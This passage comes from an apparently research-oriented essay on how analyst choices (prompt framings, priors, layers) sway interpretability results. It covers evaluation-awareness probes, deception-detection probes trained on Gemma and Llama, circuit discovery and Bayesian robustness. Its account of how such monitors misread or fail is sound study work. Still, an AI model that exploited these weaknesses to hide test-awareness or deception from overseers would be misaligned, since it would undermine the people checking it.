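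Uri Simonsohn and colleagues published a related method, specification curve analysis, in 2020. They sort the estimates from smallest to largest, plot them as a curve, and mark below each one the choices that produced it. They also compute a p-value for the whole curve. In their best-known example, they ran 1,728 specifications to test a claim that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people, and found that support for the claim depended on choices such as whether to remove outliers.

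Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, divides the variation among its causes. It distinguishes the object being measured, such as a student or a model, from the facets, which are the choices involved in measuring it. It then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from the object, from each facet, and from their interactions. Suppose two models have these scores under two prompts:

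| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Both models average 0.70 and so do both prompts, so neither model nor prompt explains any of the variance by itself. All of it comes from their interaction, because the prompt determines which model ranks higher. More test items would make the four numbers more precise, but the ranking would still reverse when the prompt changes.

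### Thirty-six ways to announce a test

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applies this theory to probes for evaluation awareness. Several earlier studies used such probes to examine whether larger models are more aware of being tested. These studies compute a difference-of-means direction from prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that describe ordinary use, then score each model by how well its direction separates test items from real requests. The method leaves the wording of the prompts to the analyst.

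Noël wrote six evaluation framings, such as a benchmark or a monitored trial, and six deployment framings, such as a private chat, and combined them into 36 pairs. The task text inside the framings was identical, so only the framing could change the direction. The score was the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, as in the earlier studies. Noël computed it on 400 items from the Situational Awareness Dataset for four Qwen2.5 models. The table shows three pairs that all use a monitored trial as the evaluation framing. The last column gives r, the correlation between the score and the logarithm of model size.

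| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model that serves an app's users | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

Someone who used the first pair would conclude that evaluation awareness grows with model size, while someone who used the third would conclude that it shrinks. The negative trend comes almost entirely from the smallest model, since the other three have nearly the same score. Across all 36 pairs, r ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, with 21 positive values and 15 negative ones.

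A range that wide could arise by chance. If four normally distributed scores have no relation to size, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, so 36 independent draws would cover nearly the whole interval. Noël therefore checked whether the slopes were just noise from the choice of test items. Slopes from two random halves of the items correlated at 0.78, or 0.87 after a standard correction for using half the data. Each pair of framings therefore orders these four models in a repeatable way, but the orderings have no consistent relation to size.

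Noël also describes a lapse in the analysis of this question. An early version used a different measure of agreement and reached the weaker verdict. After seeing the data, Noël changed the measure and its threshold, which reversed the verdict. Noël later returned to the original threshold and relied only on the correlation between slopes.

The directions also differed between pairs of framings. Two directions from the same pair, computed on different halves of the texts, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from two different pairs had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. This result covers ten models from four families. Unrelated directions would be close to perpendicular, so the framings do share something, which could be evaluation awareness or some other feature of text openly presented as a test.

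Two published studies disagree about the trend. Chaudhary and colleagues found in 2025 that scores rise with model size (r = +0.600 over 15 models), while Manek found a negative correlation in 2026 over 11 models. Noël notes that both correlations lie within the range from the 36 pairs and attributes the disagreement to framing. But that range covers nearly every possible correlation, so it would contain almost any two results. The studies also tested different generations of models, so framing is only one possible reason they disagree.

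### Why more test items don't help

In Noël's main design, differences between the models account for 0.8% of the variance in the scores. To find out how well the scores rank the models, Noël uses a reliability coefficient:

reliability = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(kn))

M is the variance between models, F the variance from the interaction of model and framing, I the variance from the interaction of model and test items, and R the remainder. The analyst averages over k pairs of framings and n blocks of items. Anything that raises or lowers every model's score equally is left out, because it doesn't affect the ranking. A reliability near 1 means that new framings and new items would give much the same ranking. Researchers often treat 0.80 as adequate.

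The published figures imply that if M is 1, F is about 46, I about 3.4 and R about 6. This gives:

| Pairs of framings | Blocks of items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.021 |
| Unlimited | 4 | 0.541 |

More items reduce only I and R. With one pair of framings, F stays at 46, so reliability can't exceed 1/47. More framings reduce F and R but leave I/4, about 0.85, so reliability can't exceed 1/1.85. Extra items are therefore worth collecting only after an analyst has used many framings.

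These figures suggest that even unlimited framings wouldn't reach 0.80 with four blocks of items. But Noël calculates that about nine pairs would be enough if the models differ as much as their published scores imply. Those scores span 0.102, while averages over the 36 pairs span only 0.023.

A simpler check leads to the same conclusion. Each pair of framings produces a ranking of the four models, and Kendall's W measures how well the 36 rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. W was 0.066, compared with a median of 0.740 in simulations where the models really differed.

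In an extended design, Noël also varied details that the published descriptions don't specify, including which layers to search, whether to drop whitespace tokens before averaging, whether to shorten long prompts, and how to encode line breaks. Twelve variants fit the same published description, and the choice among them accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component. At one point in the project, changing only the line-break encoding reversed the sign of a main result. A shift that affects all models equally doesn't distort comparisons within one study, but it makes scores from different studies hard to compare.

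The main weakness is the number of models. An estimate of the variance between models from only four of them is very rough, and Chaudhary and colleagues had left the Qwen family out of their main analysis. They did so because its smaller models scored unusually high, and they cited reports that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. Leaked questions should raise a small model's score under any framing, but in Noël's data the small models beat the large ones under exactly half of the 36 pairs. Noël also repeated the experiment on two other families:

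| Family | Sizes tested | Range of r | Pairs with positive r | Variance due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | −0.988 to +0.939 | 58% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 | 6 | −0.622 to +0.999 | 67% | 3.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | −0.843 to +0.995 | 83% | 13.1% |

In all three families, the model-by-framing interaction was larger than both the differences between models and the model-by-item interaction, so the 0.8% figure doesn't carry over. With OLMo-2, reliability for a single pair of framings was still poor, at 0.263, and about ten pairs would be enough to reach 0.80.

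Variance shares also depend on which models the analyst compares. When Noël added SmolLM2, a family of much smaller models, to a comparison between families, the comparison's reliability rose from 0.00002 to 0.640. The difference in size made the families easier to tell apart, but the measurement itself hadn't improved.

### Scores for a direction without content

Almost any direction scores above zero on this measure, because the analyst ignores the sign and keeps the best layer. The test items make this worse, because the "testing" items are mostly multiple-choice questions and the "deployment" items are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993.

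Manek subtracted one activation from the other in each of the study's 204 question pairs and averaged the differences. Noël built a content-free baseline from the same pairs by reversing the sign of a random selection of the differences before averaging them. This keeps the texts, layers and scoring rule but removes any consistent contrast.

These meaningless directions scored between 70% and 116% of the values Manek published for four models. Manek's released code contains two ways to format the prompts and doesn't record which one produced the results. One model beat the baseline by two standard deviations under the first format, two others did under the second, and none did under both. The published score for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.190, was below the baseline average under either format. Because the test items differ so much in form, the scores are poor evidence of evaluation awareness, though,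 as Noël says, this doesn't mean the probes detect nothing.

One published claim held up when Noël estimated how much Chaudhary and colleagues had gained by picking the best layer and subtracted that gain from their scores. The correlation with model size fell only from 0.600 to 0.561. This check was weaker than one using the content-free direction, which would have required running all 15 models, and it didn't vary the framing.

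Manek's claim that the best layer shifts with model size was less well supported. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83% of it. AUROC is nearly equal across the top-scoring layers, so small changes in the data move the peak a long way.

### Prompts for deception probes

The wording of the training prompts also has the largest effect on results in probes for deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B using Apollo Research's instructed-pairs design. They varied the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the set of facts, the tokens to average over and the layer. They then measured how much of the variance in AUROC each choice explained, and repeated the analysis on a second model.

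| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Remainder | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on how different the options were. The researchers wrote prompts for everything from white lies to forged evidence, but on Gemma they tried only layers 20, 25 and 31. If they had included the first few layers, the layer's share would probably have been much larger. Unlike Noël's 0.8%, the shares measure how much a probe's accuracy varies within one model, not whether two models would change places.

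Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, because the facts have little effect. But every fact appears with both prompts, so the facts can't predict the label. The variance would therefore look much the same if the probes had learned some other effect of the wording, such as playing a dishonest character. The Apollo probes' false alarms on sarcasm and acting make this a real possibility.

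Changing the prompts can turn a lie-detection probe that does worse than chance into one that works moderately well. On questions from the MASK benchmark, where a model has a reason to misstate facts it knows, the AUROC was 0.374 with the default prompts and 0.697 with prompts about giving a convenient answer instead of an accurate one. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the default prompts, 0.721 with the best single pair, and 0.797 with the best pair for each dataset.

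The last average is somewhat too high because the researchers picked each winner on the same data they used to score it. When they picked the winner on half of a dataset, it also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so some of the advantage is real. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore differed between honest and deceptive answers even where the default probe failed, although the directly trained probes may have relied on confounds.

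### A comparison from circuit discovery

Methods that don't use probes have similar problems. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether competent analysts using the same software would describe a network's circuit the same way. The question matters legally because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document the general logic of those systems.

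Mahale registered the analysis plan in advance and took every option from published software. The task was for GPT-2 small to complete sentences like the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango. Mahale varied seven choices, including how to rank the connections, how to disable them, how to measure success and how large a circuit to keep. One method of ranking crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the rule for choosing its size, so 7,561 were usable.

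A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale then computed two figures:

- **The flip rate** is the chance that two specifications drawn at random give different statements.
- **The modal share** is the share of specifications that give the most common statement.

If n_c specifications out of N give statement c, then

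flip rate = 1 − [sum over statements of n_c(n_c − 1)] / [N(N − 1)]

For example, if six specifications out of ten point to early layers and four to late layers, the flip rate is 1 − (30 + 12)/90, or 53%, and the modal share is 60%. Mahale proposes that a provider should file a statement only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. Even the loosest tolerance in the plan, 20%, requires a modal share of at least 80%.

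The actual modal share was 41.1% and the flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, the highest possible flip rate was about 89%. The most common statement was that a distributed circuit lay in the early layers, and the next most common, at 28.5%, was that a sparse one lay in the late layers. When Mahale compared only specifications that measured success in the same way, the flip rate was still 59.4%.

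The strictest test removed size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size. The flip rate fell to 27.1%, still above the 20% threshold for instability that Mahale had set in advance. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 38.2%, so the discovery methods did better than chance. With the original statements, circuits of 5,000 or 10,000 connections never disagreed with others of their size, but smaller ones did 34 to 58% of the time.

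The pooled figures give one measure of success more weight than planned because the unusable specifications were unevenly spread across the four measures. That measure lost almost none of its specifications, while the other three lost 63 to 78% of theirs, so it makes up 52% of the final set instead of the planned 25%. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale has registered a replication on a second model but hasn't yet run it.

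*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* makes it less likely that the result is peculiar to GPT-2. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) studied three tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and found that the circuits changed substantially both when they resampled the input texts and when they changed the method. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy for the sensitivity to input texts. Its method runs circuit discovery on many random subsets of the examples and keeps only the components selected consistently. This guarantees, with high confidence, that changing a few examples won't alter the selection, but it doesn't cover the choice of discovery method.

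### Can a grid exaggerate instability?

Running many versions of an analysis can exaggerate how far results move if it includes versions that nobody should run or that answer different questions. In 2025 two political scientists ran 3.6 billion specifications and concluded that results in their field lacked robustness. Katrin Auspurg objected that many of the specifications were unjustified. As Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman recount in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, she found that much of the variation came from models that no longer made sense once one had chosen a clear quantity to estimate.

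*A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examines three well-known multiverse analyses, keeping only the specifications that fit an explicit account of what causes what. One finding of fragility held up, another came from specifications that no such account supported, and the third was reversed.

This objection partly applies to Natarajan and colleagues. White lies and forged evidence are different kinds of deception, so part of the 70.6% reflects differences in what is being measured. They would probably agree, since they recommend a separate probe for each kind. The objection is weaker against Mahale. Some of the measures of success do test different things, such as whether the circuit can do the task alone and whether the network fails without it, but holding the measure fixed removed only about a fifth of the flip rate.

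For Noël's study, the answer depends on what the framings are supposed to measure. They differ in more than whether a test is under way. The private chat is a casual conversation with one person, while the agent is in the middle of a long job, so each pair arguably measures a different contrast. But the published studies each used one contrast and treated the score as a measure of evaluation awareness in general. If the contrasts measure different things, a score from one of them still doesn't support that reading.

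A grid can also leave out defensible options. Mahale calls the 73.2% a lower bound for this reason, but new options that mostly gave the most common statement would lower the flip rate. Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Making Uncertainty Visible*, acknowledge that choosing which combinations to run gives analysts further freedom, and recommend registering the list in advance.

### Why a share of results is not a probability

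In Noël's analysis, 21 of 36 correlations were positive, or 58%, but that share depends on what the analyst put in the grid. It would have been 33% (4 of 12) if Noël had used only the private-chat and coding-tool framings for deployment, and 71% (17 of 24) without those two framings. The 58% is therefore not the probability that evaluation awareness grows with size in these models. Rohrer and colleagues warn against this misreading, which they call the "illusion of probability", a term they take from earlier work on how people read multiverse plots.

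*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (Saraceno and Calcagnì, 2026) likewise doesn't treat specifications as a random sample from a larger population, or give their frequencies a direct probabilistic meaning. Specifications also overlap. Noël's 36 pairs came from only 12 framings, and every pair used the same four models and the same test items. Even if all 36 correlations had been positive, one artifact could have produced them all, such as a response to multiple-choice formatting that grows with model size. Similarly, a high modal share shows that analysts who choose from the grid will usually agree, but the result they agree on could still be wrong.

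Rohrer and colleagues discuss a more cautious reading, in which any result from a justified specification counts as possible, however rare it is. On that reading, Noël's data leave open whether the trend in Qwen2.5 is positive or negative, provided that there are justified framings that produce each sign. To assign probabilities, an analyst would have to say how plausible each specification was before seeing its result, and how much the specifications share the same errors.

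## Can Bayesian model comparison choose the right probe?

Bayesian model comparison is a standard way to turn such judgements into probabilities. The analyst decides how plausible each probe class is in advance, then multiplies that by the probability of the observed labels under the class. This second quantity is the marginal likelihood, or evidence. It is the average fit of all the probes in the class, weighted by the prior over their weights w:

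evidence = ∫ p(labels | activations, w) p(w) dw

### Why unneeded flexibility lowers the evidence

Suppose an analyst has ten examples with yes-or-no labels, and one feature of the activations matches all ten. Class A contains two probes, one that outputs the feature and one that outputs its opposite, and each has a prior probability of 1/2. Class B contains a probe for every possible labelling of the ten examples, and its prior is spread evenly over all 1,024. Both classes contain a probe that fits perfectly, so they tie on best fit. But the evidence is 1/2 for A and 1/1,024 for B, which favours A by a factor of 512.

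B scores badly because the probabilities a class assigns to all possible labellings must add up to 1. B can fit any labelling, so the one that occurred gets only a small share. If the labels had followed some other pattern, A's evidence would have been zero and B's would still have been 1/1,024.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, give a useful approximation for a probe with one weight:

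evidence ≈ fit of the best weight × (posterior width / prior width)

The ratio of the posterior's width to the prior's is called the Occam factor. With several weights, there is roughly one factor for each. If the data leave a weight undetermined, its posterior is as wide as its prior and the factor is 1, so the weight adds no penalty. The penalty comes from weights that have a wide prior and that the data confine to a narrow range.

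### Comparing representations by their evidence

To compare networks, Immer and colleagues treated a representation (the vectors a network produces) and a probe as a single model, and computed the evidence for each pair. They scored each representation by the highest evidence that any probe in a family achieved with it. The family included linear probes and neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 100 units. For each probe, they tuned the strength of the L2 penalties to maximize the evidence.

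They applied this to 28 tasks, including predicting tense and case in six languages. FastText's fixed word vectors beat BERT on tense, while BERT was better at labelling grammatical relations between words. Since BERT can't in theory hold less information than fastText, the evidence must measure something closer to ease of extraction. For both, the best probe on word-level tasks usually had a hidden layer. The networks all date from 2020 or earlier, so the rankings are mostly of historical interest.

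Random representations never scored higher than trained ones. But the random representations were drawn afresh for each example, so they contained no information about the text. This makes them a much weaker baseline than a network with random weights, and the result doesn't show that the model evidence would separate a trained network from an untrained one.

For one task, English part-of-speech tagging with a linear probe, Immer and colleagues used automatic relevance determination, which gives every weight its own penalty and tunes all the penalties together. For each representation, the penalties fell into two groups, and those in one group were strong enough to switch their weights off. Immer and colleagues suggest that the method could help find which neurons carry a property. But if two neurons always have the same activation, the evidence depends only on the sum of their prior variances,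 so it can't determine which one to keep. The result could then be as arbitrary as the L1 selection of hallucination neurons.

Immer and colleagues wanted to free probing results from the choice of probe, so they replaced one fixed probe with a family. But they still chose the family, the Gaussian priors and equal starting odds for every pair. They also had to approximate the evidence, because nobody can compute it exactly for these probes. They used the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a single Gaussian around the best weights. Lotfi and colleagues object that a neural network's posterior has many peaks. For example, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the output. The posterior of a linear probe of this kind has only one peak, so counting a single peak puts probes with hidden layers at a disadvantage, and this error can't explain why those probes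 usually won.

Lotfi and colleagues raise the more basic objection that high evidence doesn't imply good predictions on new data. The evidence is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each label after learning from the earlier ones, so poor early predictions count as much as good later ones. They propose using the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms. In the earlier example of two properties whose labels took 230 and 370 bits to send, leaving out the first 400 labels reduces both totals to 60 bits. Someone choosing a probe as an alarm should care about the later predictions, but someone studying how readily a network's activations yield a property has a reason to count the early ones too.

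### Probes that report their uncertainty

The same mathematics can produce a probe that estimates its own uncertainty. In *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023) start with a probability distribution over classifiers and update it with labelled examples. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions, and theirs is equivalent to a distribution over linear functions of rescaled activations.

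Their Gaussian process probe distinguishes two reasons for an output near 0.5. The label may be fuzzy, as when people disagree about whether an olive is a fruit, or the probe may have seen too few similar examples. In one test, they flipped half of the positive labels at random and compared their probe with an ensemble of 100 ordinary linear probes, each trained on a random redraw of the data. With eight or more examples, the ensemble gave probabilities near 0 or 1, while the Gaussian process probe gave probabilities around 0.5 with high confidence. They tested only image models.

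This confidence depends on settings the user chooses. Before any data, the probability of a positive label has a Beta(ε, ε) distribution. One positive example changes the distribution at that example's point to Beta(ε + s, ε), where s is the weight of an observation. With Wang and colleagues' settings, ε = 0.1 and s = 5, one positive example raises the expected probability from 0.5 to 5.1/5.2, or 0.98. With ε = 1 and s = 1, the same example raises it only to 0.67.

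The probe class matters too. In the Othello-GPT example, no linear probe can read a piece's colour from the two directions that determine it. With plenty of data, this probe would settle on 0.5 with high confidence, and a user would wrongly conclude that colour is a fuzzy concept for the network.

In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) used Bayesian linear models for a different purpose, to estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. They divided multiple-choice questions into those the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. For each group, they trained Bayesian regressions to predict each layer's activations from the previous layer's. On a new question, they measured which group's regressions predicted the activations better, then used a final regression to combine these measurements into one score.

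The table gives AUROCs for detecting correct answers, with the best of six Bayesian versions in the last column.

| Model | Probability the model gave its answer | Regression on raw activations | Best Bayesian version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.770 |

Dakhmouche and colleagues emphasize the improvement over the model's own probabilities, which was statistically significant for three of the four models. But a regression on the raw activations achieved nearly all of that improvement. The Bayesian step added less than 0.001 each time, less than the variation between repeated runs. For open-ended questions they left the step out to save computation, and their probe still did better than the other methods they tried.

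A Bayesian probe can still be useful when a confound is present. In the earlier two-input example, an ordinary L2 probe gives a score of −0.98 when the concept z is 1 and the confound s is −1, without warning that this combination was absent from the training data. A Bayesian linear probe with prior variance C gives the same mean score with a standard deviation of 1.99√C. With C = 1, its 95% interval runs from −4.9 to 2.9, which shows the user that the score is uncertain. Changing only the prior variance, to C = 0.01, narrows the interval to between −1.37 and −0.59, which excludes the intended answer of 1.

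Similarly, if the labels record popularity when the analyst meant them to record truth, more data will narrow the interval around a wrong answer.

### How the width of a prior can reverse a conclusion

Bayesian comparisons are even more sensitive to the prior than these intervals are. Suppose an analyst has 100 pairs of prompts, one from a test and one from ordinary use, and subtracts a probe's score on one from its score on the other. The differences have a known standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.25, so z = 0.25 × √100 = 2.5. The analyst compares two hypotheses: the true average difference is zero, or it comes from a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation t. The ratio of their evidences, called the Bayes factor, is

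Bayes factor for an effect = (1 + nt²)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × nt²/(1 + nt²)]

With n = 100 and z = 2.5, this gives:

| Prior standard deviation t | Bayes factor for an effect | 95% interval for the effect, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.4 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.05 to 0.44 |
| 2.26 | 1.0 | 0.05 to 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.45 |

The data favour an effect by more than 5 to 1 with t = 0.2, but favour no effect by more than 4 to 1 with t = 10. The interval hardly changes between t = 1 and t = 10, because 100 observations outweigh either prior. The Bayes factor falls because the wider prior puts most of its probability on differences of several standard deviations, which the data make very unlikely.

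Lovric (2025) proves in *The Bayes factor reversal paradox* that whenever z is above 1 or below −1, the conclusion reverses at exactly one value of t, which here is 2.26. Few people would defend a prior of t = 10, which implies that a typical effect is ten times the spread of the individual differences. But analysts sometimes choose very wide priors to appear neutral, and *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) warns that no prior is uninformative in this kind of comparison.

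More reasonable priors can also disagree when the result is weaker. With z = 2 and the same number of prompts, the reversal comes at t = 0.70. But Bayes factors near the reversal point are close to 1, and *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* treats anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. In Lovric's main example, two analysts get Bayes factors of 0.83 and 1.47 in favour of no effect. Lovric calls these opposite conclusions, but both are inconclusive by that standard.

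Comparisons between probe classes can be much more sensitive to the width of the priors, because each weight contributes its own Occam factor. If one class has 20 extra weights that the data determine precisely, making the priors on those weights ten times wider divides the class's evidence by about 10²⁰ but barely changes the probe's predictions.

### Tuning the prior on the data

Analysts can avoid setting a prior's width arbitrarily by choosing the width with the highest evidence, a method called empirical Bayes. In the example above, this gives t = 0.23 and a Bayes factor of 5.5, and rules out a prior as wide as t = 10. The method can also prevent overfitting. When Immer and colleagues gave a linear probe for German part-of-speech tags too weak a penalty, its predictions on new words got worse. The probe's evidence also fell, so they could have detected the problem from the training data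 alone.

However, a tuned prior no longer represents what the analyst thought before seeing the data. The Bayes factor for an effect equals 1 when t = 0, so its maximum over t is at least 1. An analyst who chooses t to maximize the Bayes factor can therefore never find evidence against an effect.

Tuning can also produce false certainty. Suppose an analyst wants to know which neurons carry a signal, gives each neuron the same prior probability p of being included, and tunes p to maximize the overall evidence. *Bayes and empirical-Bayes multiplicity adjustment in the variable-selection problem* (2010) shows that if the model with no neurons has even slightly more evidence than any other, the tuned value is p = 0, and the analysis concludes with probability 1 that no neuron carries the signal. This happens because the overall evidence is an average over all the models, weighted by their prior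 probabilities, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best one. *Bayes and empirical Bayes* (2012) advises against tuning the scale of a prior this way unless strong shrinkage is wanted.

An analyst can average over t instead of maximizing the evidence, but then has to choose a prior for t. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) instead estimates the prior's scale before fitting, from how far the labels depart from the original model's predictions. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, this gave better-calibrated predictions than maximizing the evidence. The method is for fine-tuning rather than probing, and it still uses the training labels.

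No method can resolve aliasing using only labels on which the two readings agree. On the ally trials in Jayabahu's game, the true answer and the prescribed answer are identical, so any probe class with any prior has the same evidence for both. The Bayes factor between them is 1, however many ally trials the analyst collects.

The two-input example shows the same problem inside a single probe. If both weights share one prior variance, the evidence is highest at C = 1/101, or about 0.01. This is almost exactly the prior that made the probe confident in a wrong answer. Giving each weight its own prior variance, v₁ for the concept and v₂ for the confound, doesn't help. Every training example requires w₁ + 10w₂ = 1, and before the data this sum has variance v₁ + 100v₂. The evidence depends only on that total and is highest when it equals 1, which leaves infinitely many equally good priors:

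| v₁ (concept) | v₂ (confound) | Average score when z = 1 and s = −1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Exactly 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 0 | −1.96 to 1.96 |
| 1/101 | 1/101 | −0.98 | −1.37 to −0.59 |
| 0 | 0.01 | −1 | Exactly −1 |

All four priors have the same evidence, which is the highest possible. The first prior gives a probe that reads only the concept, and the last gives one that reads only the confound, both with complete confidence. As before, one noise-free counterexample would break the tie.

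## What can be concluded when the choice of prior is disputed?

An analyst who doesn't want to choose between the four priors in that example can still report that all four lead to the correct output whenever the concept and the confound agree. When the concept and the confound disagree, the score depends entirely on the prior, so the analyst should treat it as unknown.

In robust Bayesian analysis, which Basu and colleagues credit the statistician James Berger with popularizing, the analyst chooses a set of priors instead of one. The analyst then finds the lowest and highest posterior values that the set allows and asserts only what holds across the whole range.

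Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2018), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, give several reasons why an analyst may have more than one reasonable prior. Turning an expert's knowledge into a distribution may take too long, two analysts may have beliefs they can't reconcile, or the model may be too complex for anyone to express their beliefs as a distribution. The last problem is common with probes, because nobody has prior beliefs about each of 8,192 weights.

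### Contaminated priors

A common way to build such a set is to start from a base prior p₀ and allow for the possibility that it is partly wrong:

p = (1 − ε)p₀ + εq

q can be any distribution. With ε = 0.1, the analyst keeps 90% of the weight on the base prior and lets a critic distribute the other 10% however they like.

Let A be the claim of interest and P₀(A) its posterior probability under the base prior. We can work out how far a critic could lower it:

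1. Under the base prior, each hypothesis adds its prior probability times its likelihood (the probability it gives to the data) to the marginal likelihood, m₀. The hypotheses in A contribute m₀P₀(A) of this total.
2. Under the contaminated prior, the base prior's contributions shrink to (1 − ε)m₀ in total and (1 − ε)m₀P₀(A) for A.
3. The critic does the most damage by putting all of q on the hypothesis outside A with the greatest likelihood, L. This adds εL to the total and nothing to A.

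Dividing A's contribution by the total gives

lowest posterior of A = P₀(A) / [1 + εL/((1 − ε)m₀)]

Al-Labadi and Evans (2015), in *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict*, attribute this result to Huber (1973) and also give the matching upper bound. For a claim with P₀(A) = 0.95, the lower bounds are:

| L/m₀ | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
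| 1 | 0.941 | 0.855 |
| 5 | 0.904 | 0.611 |
| 20 | 0.790 | 0.295 |

Two analysts could therefore both report a posterior of 0.95 even though one result is much easier to overturn than the other. The results would differ in L/m₀, the ratio of the best rival's fit to the base prior's average fit.

In the example from the discussion of Bayes factors, a probe's scores differed by 0.25 on average across 100 pairs of prompts, with a standard deviation of 1. Let A be the claim that the true average difference is positive. With a normal prior of standard deviation t = 1, the posterior probability of A is 0.994, and 10% contamination can lower it only to 0.946. With t = 10, the posterior probability is also 0.994, but the same contamination can lower it to 0.668. This happens because the wide prior puts little probability near the observed difference, which makes m₀ small. An analyst who chose the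 wide prior to seem neutral would make the conclusion easier to dispute.

A small m₀ can also come from prior-data conflict, where the true value lies in the tails of the prior. Al-Labadi and Evans show that the inferences they study are robust when there is no such conflict but may not be otherwise.

### Truth or the prescribed answer

The simplest dispute about a probe involves only two hypotheses. Suppose a probe reads either the true answer or the prescribed one, as in Jayabahu's game, where a model tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. People disagree about which is more likely, and their prior probabilities for "truth" range from 0.1 to 0.9. By Bayes' rule,

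posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

On ally trials the likelihood ratio is 1, so the range stays at 0.1 to 0.9 however many of them the analyst adds.

Rival trials can change it. As an illustration, suppose each rival trial favours truth nine to one, meaning that the probe's output is nine times as probable if the probe reads the truth. If the trials are independent, the ratios multiply:

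| Rival trials | Combined likelihood ratio | Range of posteriors for "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1–0.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.5–0.988 |
| 2 | 81 | 0.9–0.9986 |
| 3 | 729 | 0.988–0.9998 |

Three well-chosen examples nearly settle a dispute that a million ally trials would not help resolve. If each example instead favoured the prescribed answer nine to one, as might happen with Jayabahu's ally-trained probe on Gemma, the range of probabilities for "truth" would fall to between 0.0002 and 0.012.

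The calculation depends heavily on the three prompts being independent. If they share a template, and some quirk of that template determines the probe's output, they may provide little more evidence than one prompt. The range would then be about 0.5 to 0.988.

It also assumes that people agree on the likelihood ratio. If their estimates for each trial range between 3 to 1 and 27 to 1 in favour of truth, someone with a prior of 0.1 could have a posterior as low as 0.75 after three trials.

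More seriously, the two hypotheses may not be the only ones. The probe might be reading a copy of the secret bit left over from the prompt, which matches the truth on every trial. Suppose the analyst starts with equal odds on truth and the prescribed answer, then allows 10% contamination by a third hypothesis that predicts every trial as well as truth does. The lower bound for "truth" is about 0.82 after three rival trials, and it stays there however many more the analyst adds. Rival trials separate truth from the prescribed answer but not from the copied bit, so the analyst needs a new kind of example, such as the version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit.

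Some conclusions don't depend on the disputed prior. Al-Labadi and Evans measure evidence by the relative belief ratio, which is a hypothesis's posterior probability divided by its prior probability. The hypothesis with the highest ratio is the same for every prior over the hypotheses. In the two-hypothesis example, it is "truth" after a single rival trial, whether its prior probability is 0.1 or 0.9. On ally trials both ratios are exactly 1, so those trials provide no evidence either way, whatever the prior. The ratio still depends on how probable each hypothesis makes the data, and for a real probe that probability depends on the priors on its weights.

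### Checking small changes to the prior

Finding the lowest and highest posterior values over a large set of priors is often too hard to compute. Giordano and colleagues discuss a cheaper alternative, local sensitivity, which is the rate at which a posterior average changes as the analyst adjusts a setting of the prior. If g is the quantity of interest, θ stands for the unknown parameters and a is the setting, then

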